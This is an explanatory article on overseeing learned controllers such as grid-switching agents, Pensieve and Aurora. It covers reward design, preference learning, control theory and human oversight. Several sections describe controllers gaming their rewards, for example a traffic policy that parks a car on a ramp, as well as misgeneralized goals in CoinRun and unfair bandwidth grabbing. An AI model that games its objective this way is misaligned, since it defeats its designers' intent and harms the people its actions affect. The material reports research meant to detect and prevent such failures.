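# Overseeing AI systems that have no conversational channel to their operators

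## What are learned controllers, and why can nobody talk to them?

A learned controller is a system that picks actions from measurements using a rule learned from data, with no language going in or out. Engineers have built such controllers to open and close connections between lines in power grids, set how fast a sender transmits on a computer network, order stock for warehouses, and rank the items on a web page. An operator can instruct a chatbot in ordinary words and ask for its reasons, but a learned controller only takes in a fixed list of numbers and returns another list. The operator can't warn it that a storm is due this afternoon unless the storm already shows up in one of those numbers, and can't ask it afterwards why it opened a particular line.

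The people who run such a system have to rely instead on the objective they train it on, the tests they run beforehand, the records it leaves, and the equipment around it that can block or replace an action. How well these work depends a good deal on how the controller acquired its rule.

### How a controller learns its rule

Most of the controllers discussed here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works by trial and error. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) gives the standard formulation. At each time step, the controller receives an observation *s*, a set of numbers describing its current surroundings, and takes an action *a*. The surroundings change, partly because of the action, and the controller receives a reward *r*, a number that scores the result. The policy, written π(*a*|*s*), is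 the learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given an observation.

Training adjusts the policy to make the reward large over time and not merely at the next step. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of a discounted sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away weighs about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value function V(*s*) is the expected size of this sum when the controller starts from *s* and follows its policy from then on. A training algorithm can estimate it piece by piece, because the value of one state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

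V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

When the estimated value of a state disagrees with what happens next, the algorithm adjusts the estimate slightly to reduce the difference. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, the value function or both. Nobody writes or labels the network's weights, and the value it computes forecasts total reward without showing where that reward will come from.

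Trial and error on a live power grid would cause blackouts, so engineers normally train controllers in a simulator. Simulation is also fast. Pensieve, a controller for video streaming, went through 100 hours of simulated video downloads in ten minutes. However, the resulting policy fits the simulator, which always leaves out some part of the real system.

### Four settings

The grid entry in the table below follows the tasks in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that researchers designed with grid operators. The network entry follows Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) introduced in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*. The stock and recommendation entries describe common arrangements, which vary by company.

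| Setting | What the controller observes | What it outputs | How often it decides | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid switching and redispatch | Generator output, demand, status and capacity of each line | A switching action, or a change in generator output | Every 5 minutes, in simulation | The transmission system operator |
| Video bitrate | Recent network speed, download times, seconds of video in the buffer | One of six quality levels | Once per chunk of about 4 seconds | The streaming service |
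| Inventory | Stock on hand, orders in transit, recent sales, forecasts | A quantity to order for each product | Often daily or weekly | The company's supply planners |
| Recommendation ranking | A user's recent activity, the candidate items | An ordering of the items | At each page load or refresh | The platform's product and engineering teams |

### Grid2Op and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

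Operators in a grid control room have to keep every transmission line below its thermal limit, hold voltage in a safe range and match generation to demand. Physics determines which lines the power flows through, so when one line goes out of service, its power spreads over the remaining lines and may overload them. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by redispatch, which means changing how much power stations produce and compensating their owners. They can also change the topology, meaning how lines and substations are connected, which costs almost nothing because it only requires operating remote switches.

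Choosing a grid topology is hard because there are so many options. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 possible reconfigurations at a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 at some individual substations in larger test grids. No existing method finds the best one at realistic scale, and operators still choose by hand from past practice. For this reason RTE, the French transmission operator, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network challenge in 2019 and invited researchers to try reinforcement learning on the problem. Van der Sar and colleagues list competitions through 2023.

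RTE also supplies the simulator, an open-source package called Grid2Op. It advances a model grid in five-minute steps, computes the power flows, limits how fast generators can change output and imposes a waiting period before a disconnected line can return to service. It can also schedule maintenance and cut lines at random to imitate bad weather. In RL2Grid, which builds on Grid2Op, a full task lasts a month of simulated operation, and the reward at each step is a weighted sum:

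R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

The first term rewards keeping the grid running, the second reflects the spare capacity on the lines and turns negative for overloads, and the third penalizes redispatch and energy losses. The weights α, β and η set how much overloading a euro of redispatch must prevent to be worthwhile. A control-room operator makes that judgement case by case, but here someone fixes it before training starts.

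Simple agents can do well on small grids. Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, trained one on a single scenario of a 14-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point) and tested it on 1,000 others, each a week long. It ran the grid successfully in 965 of them. That is a strong result for so little training, but the agent still failed in about one simulated week out of 29, and the team presents such agents as sources of suggestions for operators. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, found that current methods struggle with a harder version of the task, in which control of a simulated grid is split among several learned agents, each with partial information.

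### Pensieve, Aurora and Sage

Networking researchers have produced some of the most thoroughly studied learned controllers, partly because good hand-written methods already exist for comparison.

Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video. A player downloads video in chunks and holds a few in a buffer; if the buffer empties, playback stalls. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) reports that Pensieve takes 25 input values and picks one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical reward for this task, which gives one point per megabit per second of quality, then subtracts ten points per second of stalling and the size of any jump in quality. A one-second stall therefore cancels the credit for two chunks at the top bitrate.

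The reward shapes behaviour in ways nobody programs. Mao and colleagues changed it to give high scores for high-definition video and low scores for anything else. The resulting controller requested the lowest quality until the buffer was full, then jumped to high definition and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. Across their main tests, Pensieve beat the best earlier methods by 12% to 25% on average viewing quality.

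Aurora handles congestion control, which means deciding how fast a computer should send data over shared links. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) describes its input as a short history of three statistics: whether delay is rising, how current delay compares with the lowest seen on the connection, and how many packets it has sent for each one acknowledged. Aurora outputs one number per interval. An output of 1 raises the sending rate by 2.5%, and a negative output lowers it. Its neural network has only two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, so it isn't hard to question because of its size.

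Sage does the same job but learned it differently. Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023), in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, recorded 13 hand-written schemes in more than 1,000 emulated network environments, which gave them over 60 million data points. They then trained Sage on these recorded sequences of observations, actions and rewards, without sending another packet. Sage takes 69 numbers as input and outputs a ratio that scales the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit. One of its two rewards scores speed, delay and loss, and the other scores how fairly it shares a link with ordinary traffic. Taking exactly the fair share scores 1, and taking double scores almost 0.

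### How a controller goes wrong

A reward can leave out something that people want. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on this formula:

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the fraction of packets that never arrive. One more packet per second offsets ten extra milliseconds of delay. The formula has no term for other traffic on the link. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) report from their earlier tests that Aurora senders fill the available bandwidth and crowd out other flows, including other Aurora flows. The missing term is a plausible cause but perhaps not the only one, since Aurora also trained without competing traffic, with a single sender on each simulated link. Jay and colleagues listed fairness among the unsolved problems.

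Adding the missing term to the reward helps within the range of conditions the controller trained on. Astraea, another learned congestion controller, includes fairness in its reward. Mazilu and colleagues found that it shared a link fairly at round-trip delays of 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range it trained on, and less fairly between 160 and 200. A difference between the conditions a controller trained in and those it now meets is called distribution shift. In the same experiments, Sage's sending rate became unstable outside its training range, swinging up and down and settling slowly.

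The size of the difference between training and operating conditions is a poor predictor of how much a learned controller's performance will drop. Aurora trained on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, yet in Jay and colleagues' single-sender tests it used links of up to 128 megabits per second almost fully. But it did badly on links with a delay of one millisecond, because real packet processing adds about a millisecond of noise that the simulator lacked. Xia and colleagues trained a congestion controller on the same synthetic range. It held up against BBR, a hand-written reference algorithm, within that range but did much worse than BBR on recordings of real networks. Training on a wider range of conditions is not enough by itself. As Xia and colleagues widened the range, the learned policies lost most of their lead over the hand-written rules, even on tests drawn from that same range.

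A controller can also fail when its reward is correct and its skills are intact. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nobody could tell from the training record which goal the agent had learned. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. That remedy works only if somebody suspects the coincidence beforehand, and an industrial controller with dozens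 of inputs has many more possible coincidences than a game does. The evidence comes from arcade games and a small grid world.

An engineer can in principle use the reward record to tell these failures apart. If the objective is wrong, reward stays high while the people affected complain. If distribution shift has made the controller incompetent, reward is low and the controller acts erratically. If its goal has misgeneralised, reward is also low, but the controller acts with clear skill. A running controller may have no reward to record, however. Sage's fairness score, for example, depends on knowing the fair share of a link. An emulator can supply that figure, but a sender on the open internet usually cannot work it out because it does not know how many others are using the link.

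### Control and oversight

Regulations and standards often ask for "human oversight" without saying what kind. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight from control. Control is operational and acts before or during an action to prevent failure, as when a hard limit caps a generator's output or an operator can refuse a proposed switch. Oversight covers work done afterwards, such as reviewing logs or investigating accidents, as well as policy and governance. Manheim and Homewood also count adversarial testing before deployment as oversight, because it finds problems but relies on some control to fix them. Similarly, an alarm that detects an anomaly is of little use without a means of intervening.

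How closely a person can oversee a controller depends largely on how often it makes decisions. Five minutes is long enough for a control-room operator to review a proposed switching action, if they can understand it. Aurora adjusts its sending rate at intervals proportional to a packet's round-trip time, often a small fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each change. Manheim and Homewood give the older example of fuel injector pumps, where engineers define the limits in advance and enforce them automatically. They also warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined answer adds only the appearance of oversight. It is easy to create such a job by accident when a controller gives no reasons for its decisions.

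### How far deployment has gone

Large online platforms use learned ranking in their everyday business, and Google has let a learned system adjust the cooling of its data centres directly. Power grids are much further behind. The clearest early case is in China, where, according to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, engineers installed a software prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company. The prototype exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and retrained periodically. Its trained agents produced actions to regulate voltage and reduce transmission losses in under 20 milliseconds. The evidence comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid, which show that such a controller can run fast enough for a real control room, but not whether any equipment ever carried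 out its actions.

More recent news from the power industry is mostly about other kinds of AI. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports $20 million in savings from AI that optimises dispatch, the choice of which plants run and when. Forecasting and conventional optimisation software can produce similar savings, so the figure is weak evidence that utilities are handing decisions to learned policies. The US Department of Energy is funding tools that support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*), but a person still takes the action. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, and that outputs they cannot audit are one obstacle to wider use. One expert told Wilden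 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done or why.

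## Which alignment methods built on dialogue still work without it?

Developers use five main methods to make a chatbot behave as people intend. They train it on people's preferences between its answers, or on a list of written principles. They test it with adversarial prompts, inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. They read the reasoning it writes out before answering, and they ask it about its own aims and knowledge. Usually only one or two steps in each method need a conversation, and engineers can often replace them. In the table below, a trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards.

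| Method for language models | Step that needs language | Replacement for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences | None | People compare trajectories |
| Training on written principles | Judging outputs against the rules | A separate language model scores the controller's actions during training |
| Training on written principles | Judging outputs against the rules | Engineers turn the rules into constraints or logical formulas |
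| Adversarial prompting | Writing the prompt and reading the reply | A program searches for the conditions in which the controller does worst |
| Reading written reasoning | The reasoning itself | Probes read information from the network's internal activations |
| Asking the model about itself | The question and the answer | Engineers change an input and see how the action changes |
| Asking the model about itself | The question and the answer | A language model describes the controller from its records |

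### Learning from preferences

Preference learning transfers most directly because it began without language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily write a reward for, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Almost anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

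The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts in a simulator while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy. A program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It assigns a number to each pairing of observation and action, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses that number as the reward.

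The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, connects the choices to the numbers. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the sums are 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the probability of choosing clip 1 is 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. Only the difference matters, so sums of 103 and 101 would give the same result. If the person chooses clip 1, the training penalty, −log P, is only 0.13 and the reward model changes little. If the person chooses clip 2, the penalty is 2.13, and training lowers the first sum and raises the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps the penalty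 for any single answer at about 3, which limits the harm from a careless answer.

On eight simulated robot tasks, the agent performed nearly as well with 700 human comparisons per task as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward, though each task had only one run with real human feedback. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

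Researchers still use the method, mostly for machines that people can watch. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) applies it to a flight controller. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human judge of a simulated robot arm with a vision-language model. A better interface also helps. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they could compare groups of clips, and seven of the ten sessions produced better policies than the pairwise interface did.

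### Can an engineer judge a trajectory by eye?

A backflip is easy to judge because everything that matters is visible. But the robot tasks Christiano and colleagues used normally penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Human judges can't see torques, so the team removed the penalties.

Hardly anything that matters on a power grid is visible. A day's trajectory is a table of thousands of numbers, so an engineer comparing two days would have to use plots or summary figures, such as the highest line loading, the number of switching actions and the cost of redispatch. A computer can calculate all of these figures, so the engineer's choices would mainly determine how much weight each one gets. In the RL2Grid reward, α, β and η set those weights. The choices are still useful, because someone who can't put a price in euros on an overload may be able to choose between two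 days of operation.

Video streaming offers better evidence, since viewers experience the result directly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Adaptive Video Streaming with Human Feedback*, used a dataset in which 32 viewers scored 1,350 streaming sessions from 0 to 100. They turned each viewer's scores into pairs and checked how often different reward formulas ranked a pair in the same order as the viewer. Pensieve's hand-written formula, which researchers had been optimising for years, agreed with viewers 61.25% of the time, only a little above the 50% or so expected by chance. A formula with four learned weights and a more refined measure of picture quality reached 67.26%, and a neural network reached 75.47%.

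Huang and colleagues found that their most accurate reward model, a neural network, was less stable than the simple formula and generalised less well, so they started training on the formula and moved gradually to the network. The resulting controller, Jade, raised the quality-of-experience score by 8% to 38% over earlier methods in simulations that replayed recorded network conditions.

Viewers also disagree with one another. *Progressive Learning with Human Feedback for Personalized Adaptive Video Streaming* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same dataset and found that the correlation between two viewers' scores was mostly below 0.2, so a reward model that pools everyone's choices may suit few of them. Individual viewers were more consistent over time. Their scores for the same video changed between sessions, but their rankings mostly stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues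 therefore built a system that collects ordinary ratings, converts them into comparisons within each session and fits a separate reward model for each viewer. Within three sessions, it improved quality of experience by 6% to 29% over the alternatives.

Their reward model also has a built-in rule that more stalling can never raise the score. Engineers could use the same safeguard elsewhere. For example, a grid engineer may not know how bad an overload is, but knows that a larger one is never better.

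### When the consequences appear hours later

The Bradley-Terry formula only counts reward inside the clip. Suppose a switching action at 9 a.m. leads to an overload at 5 p.m. With a decision every five minutes, the clip must cover 96 decisions for the person to see the harm, and a single answer doesn't identify which decision caused it. Christiano and colleagues found the same trade-off on a smaller scale, where longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame.

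Timing causes another problem, because people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without learning to score, and it played endless repetitive volleys. If each comparison required a day of real time, collecting 700 would take nearly two years.

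In *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Shi and Jones (2025) get around the delay by treating a whole day as one clip. At the end of each simulated day, the occupant of a commercial building reports whether that day was better than the one before, and an algorithm chooses the next day's heating settings. Two months of answers, about 60 comparisons, were enough because the algorithm tuned only two settings: the minimum daytime temperature and the energy price above which the building accepts a cooler room. The underlying controller used model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the building, rather than a learned policy with thousands of weights.

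When a simulated occupant's preferences depended only on cost, the method cut heating costs by up to 18.6% compared with the standard controller. When they depended only on comfort, it improved the comfort score by up to 23%. A version that didn't account for outdoor temperature did worse than the standard controller in several of eight comfort runs. An occupant may prefer today to yesterday because the weather changed, and an algorithm without that information will attribute the preference to the heating settings. The study used formulas for cost and discomfort in place of real occupants, so it doesn't test how consistently people would answer.

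Other work tries to get more out of each human judgement. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, point out that a comparison carries much less information than a measured score. They tuned an autonomous vehicle's trajectory planner by combining comparisons with easily obtained, approximate scores from simulation, which substantially reduced the number of trials that needed a person. *Human-in-the-loop* (2025) studies feedback given while a system is still settling after a change, and analyses when the person and controller together remain stable.

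### Training on written principles

To train a chatbot on written principles, developers have a language model judge its outputs against a list of rules and then train on those judgements. A learned controller can't read the rules, but a separate language model can do the judging. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, tried this on the task of setting generator output and voltage on simulated grids. At regular intervals during training, they gave a language model the state of the grid, the controller's action and the outcome, along with operating rules in plain language. The language model returned a score, Φ, which they added to the ordinary reward for low cost and few violations:

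r = βr_env + αΦ

A human expert stepped in when violations were severe or repeated, or when the score did not match the physical outcome. The expert could correct the score or rewrite the scoring guide.

On a 30-bus test grid, a controller with only the ordinary reward broke an average of 7.41% of the limits on lines, voltages and generators at each time step. The language model's scores cut this to 4.26%, and the expert's corrections then cut it to 2.53%. That grid has roughly 80 such limits, so even the best controller broke about two of them in an average hour. Its running costs were also about 10% higher than with the language model alone. On a 118-bus grid the improvement was much smaller, from 9.61% to 9.33% with the scores and 8.29% with the corrections. Tu and colleagues used one random seed and ten test days, so the change from 9.61% to 9.33% is weak evidence that the scores helped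 on the larger grid.

The expert's corrections mattered because the language model sometimes underestimated how serious a situation was. Without them, violations rose again several times during training, which Tu and colleagues attribute to misleading scores.

The rules affect the controller only through training. A developer can add a principle to a chatbot's instructions and see the effect in its next answer, but the grid controller runs without the language model and has no input for a new rule. Operators of mobile networks with open interfaces have the same difficulty. *Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (2026) notes that learned controllers usually have a fixed reward, so an operator who changes priorities may have to retrain or redesign them. If a rule is precise enough, engineers can write it as a constraint or a logical formula instead of relying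 on a language model's judgement.

### Adversarial prompts, written reasoning and self-report

Adversarial prompting needs language both to attack the model and to recognise a bad answer. With a controller, a program can instead search for the network conditions or demand patterns that produce the worst results, using a numerical score to measure how bad they are. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) does this for Pensieve, Sage and Park, the last of which distributes requests among servers. The tester has to keep the search realistic because a power grid, unlike a chatbot's users, can't produce every possible input. Finding a failure under impossible conditions is of little use to the operator.

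Written reasoning has no close equivalent in these systems. Researchers can train probes, which are small models that extract specific information from a network's internal activations. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, while a person reading a chatbot's reasoning may notice a problem nobody thought to look for.

Engineers can replace some questions about a controller's behaviour with experiments. To find out what Aurora would have done if the delay had been lower, an engineer can change that number and run the network again. The result shows what the controller does with that input, whereas a chatbot's description of itself can be wrong. It is harder to learn what the controller is aiming for, because the engineer has to guess which input to change, as with the coin in CoinRun. Engineers can also have a language model interpret the controller's records and answer questions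 about them, although its answers may also be wrong.

### The case for control theory

The methods so far provide evidence that a system behaves well in the cases people have examined. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research should aim for more and make formal control theory central. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by measuring and correcting it, and engineers already use it in many safety-critical machines. It includes methods for proving that a system will settle after a disturbance (stability analysis), calculating every state the system could get into (reachability analysis), and designing controllers that work despite limited errors in the model (robust control). Perrier contrasts such guarantees with adversarial testing, which shows safety only under specific conditions.

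A simple case shows what a guarantee involves. Suppose a controller corrects a voltage error *e* at each step by an amount proportional to the error. The controller's setting is *k*, and the equipment's response to a correction is *g*:

e_next = (1 − gk) × e

The error shrinks toward zero whenever *gk* is between 0 and 2. If the engineer measures *g* as 1 and chooses *k* = 0.8, each step removes 80% of the error. But if the true value of *g* is 3, the multiplier becomes −1.4, so the voltage swings back and forth and the error grows by 40% at each step. A more cautious engineer could choose *k* = 0.5, which is stable for any *g* between 0 and 4 but removes only half the error per step when *g* is 1. Robust control is based on this idea. The proof is sound, but somebody still has to know the range in which *g* lies.

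Critics object that modern AI systems are too complex to model this way. Perrier replies that control theory has tools for uncertain and complex systems, and that approximate models can still give useful safety bounds. The worked example in *Out of Control* does little to support this reply. It treats the training of a language model as a linear process with random noise, and its safety score as a fixed weighted sum of the model's weights. Standard formulas give the best controller for that simplified system, but real language models are far from linear.

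Perrier writes about AI systems in general, but the argument is stronger for learned controllers. Aurora's neural network is tiny, and engineers know the equations for power flow. In the heating study, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear model to a week of data from the simulated building, and the model predicted the indoor temperature over two other weeks with an average error of 0.30°C. A sender on the open internet is worse off because it has no reliable model of the other senders.

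A controller with a correct model can still behave badly if its objective is wrong. Critics of Perrier's approach cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier answers that every method that optimises something has this problem, and that robust and game-theoretic techniques can account for attempts to exploit the objective. The problem is indeed general, but that does not solve it, and the techniques protect against uncertainties that an engineer has described, such as a range for *g*. A controller proven stable and optimal under Aurora's reward, which does not account for other traffic, could still leave other users of the link with almost no bandwidth.

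Preference learning can supply an objective here, but it does not guarantee how well a controller will meet it. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) fits an objective to people's choices and gives it to a model predictive controller, which can enforce explicit constraints while it optimises. The method has produced the preferred behaviour in numerical tests on a system of oscillating masses.

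## How can an operator say what the controller should do without words?

An operator has to turn every wish into a specification, a precise statement of what the controller must do or avoid. The table shows four forms a specification can take, using a transmission line as an example. A line's loading is its current divided by its thermal limit, so a loading above 1 is an overload.

| Form | Example | What someone has to decide |
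|---|---|---|
| Reward | Subtract 5 points for each overload | How bad an overload is compared with other costs |
| Constraint | Keep loading at or below 1 | The limit, and whether it applies on average or at every step |
| Temporal logic | Bring any overload back below 1 within ten minutes | The time limits |
| Rule from older algorithms | When loading is near 1, take only actions that older methods would take | Which older methods to trust |

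### Rewards

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual video-streaming reward, which credits bitrate and penalises stalls and jumps in quality, as a formula. For a video of N chunks, the quality of experience is:

QoE = ΣRₙ − μΣTₙ − Σ|Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, here in megabits per second, and Tₙ is the number of seconds the video stalls while that chunk downloads. μ is the penalty for each second of stalling.

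Suppose a cautious controller requests three chunks at 2 megabits per second each and the video never stalls. It scores 6. A bolder controller requests chunks at 4, 4 and 2, and the video stalls for half a second. Its bitrates add up to 10, but it loses 2 points for the drop from 4 to 2 and 0.5μ for the stall, so it scores 8 − 0.5μ. The two scores are equal at μ = 4, so training favours the bolder behaviour below that value and the cautious behaviour above it. Xia and colleagues set μ to 10, which gives the bolder controller a score of 3.

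The form of the formula matters as well as its weights. One stall of half a second gets the same penalty as five stalls of a tenth of a second, and no value of μ can make the penalties differ, although viewers may find one pattern much more annoying than the other.

### What happens when the reward is wrong

Reward hacking happens when a controller earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Researchers had noticed many cases before anyone studied the problem systematically. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did so in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained policies on them and scored the results with a separate "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. Some flawed rewards gave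 the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured a substitute for the goal, or measured the right thing in only part of the system.

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. A learned policy controls a few of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short journeys, but the reward measures average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp and leave it there. This can raise the average speed even though the stopped car never finishes its journey. For example, if 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and one stops so that the other 19 can go at 22, the average rises to 20.9.

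Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden. A small network could therefore do well in a trial even if a larger one would do badly. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the written reward stayed about the same.

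Checking that a reward usually tracks the goal would not have prevented this, because in most of the tasks the written and true rewards were clearly positively correlated, even when measured on the trained policies' behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported had at least one task on which it rated a bad policy as more suspect than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

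Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later used the same simulators to look for remedies in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary driving, and assume the written reward correlates with the true one in the situations this policy normally reaches. Hacking occurs when training on the written reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

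Their remedy subtracts a penalty for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches:

written reward − k√D

D compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, and is zero when those frequencies match. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends 10%, the ratio is 100, and this situation alone adds 0.1 × (100 − 1) = 9.9 to D. In theory, the strength k should fall to zero as the correlation between the written and true rewards approaches 1.

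The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best version of the penalty for each task. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the written reward alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the written reward with a penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
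| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the base policy and the ideal one for traffic and insulin, but only about a fifth for the pandemic. The pandemic reward left out the political damage from restrictions, and staying close to a sensible policy probably can't make up for a missing goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a real operator would not have.

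Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid this reliance on the true reward by training the policy against the worst reward that still has an assumed correlation with the written one. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. One version produces a readable list of weights showing which parts of the reward the policy is most likely to exploit. That version's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on something missing from the list. The method still needs a value for the correlation, and there is no principled way to choose one.

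The insulin task shows that someone has to decide which reward counts as "true". Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true goal and health risk as the flawed substitute, because a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true goal and cost as the substitute.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a controller treat its reward as evidence of what people want, whereas controllers normally treat it as a complete account. A designer writes a reward with certain conditions in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want only in those conditions.

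In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground that has only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

Inverse reward design works backwards from the written reward to a range of possible true ones. It describes a reward by a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of the world, such as metres of grass crossed. Let φ be the feature totals that the robot collects when it follows the written reward in the training environment. The probability that *w* is what Alice really wants is then:

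P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(*w*) is how plausible those weights were beforehand, and β reflects how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z(*w*) adjusts for weights that would give almost any behaviour a high score. The training ground had no lava, so the lava total in φ is zero, and multiplying it by 0 or −100 gives the same result. Alice's reward therefore provides no evidence about lava. A robot that plans cautiously chooses a route that is acceptable even under the less favourable weights, so it goes around the lava.

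The same reasoning applies to Aurora. It trained without competing traffic, so a reward that penalised crowding out other senders would have led to the same behaviour. Inverse reward design would treat the weight on other senders' traffic as unknown instead of zero. However, Aurora would also need a measure of its effect on that traffic, which its inputs do not provide directly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where it did substantially better than following the written reward literally. Larger problems are difficult because calculating Z(*w*) exactly means working out how the robot would behave under every reward Alice might have written. Caution also gives a planner little to go on when every available action leads to unfamiliar conditions. For example, a power-grid controller can't avoid a storm the way a robot can drive around lava.

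Two later papers develop the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these rewards as evidence about one intention. This could suit a grid engineer who finds it easier to describe good operation separately for a winter evening and a summer afternoon. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written. For example, an engineer may care about four terms even if the software accepts only three.

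### Constraints

Some requirements are limits, and it is awkward to express a limit as a price. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. *CRPO* (2020) gives the standard form, shown here with a single limit:

maximise J₀(π) subject to J₁(π) ≤ d

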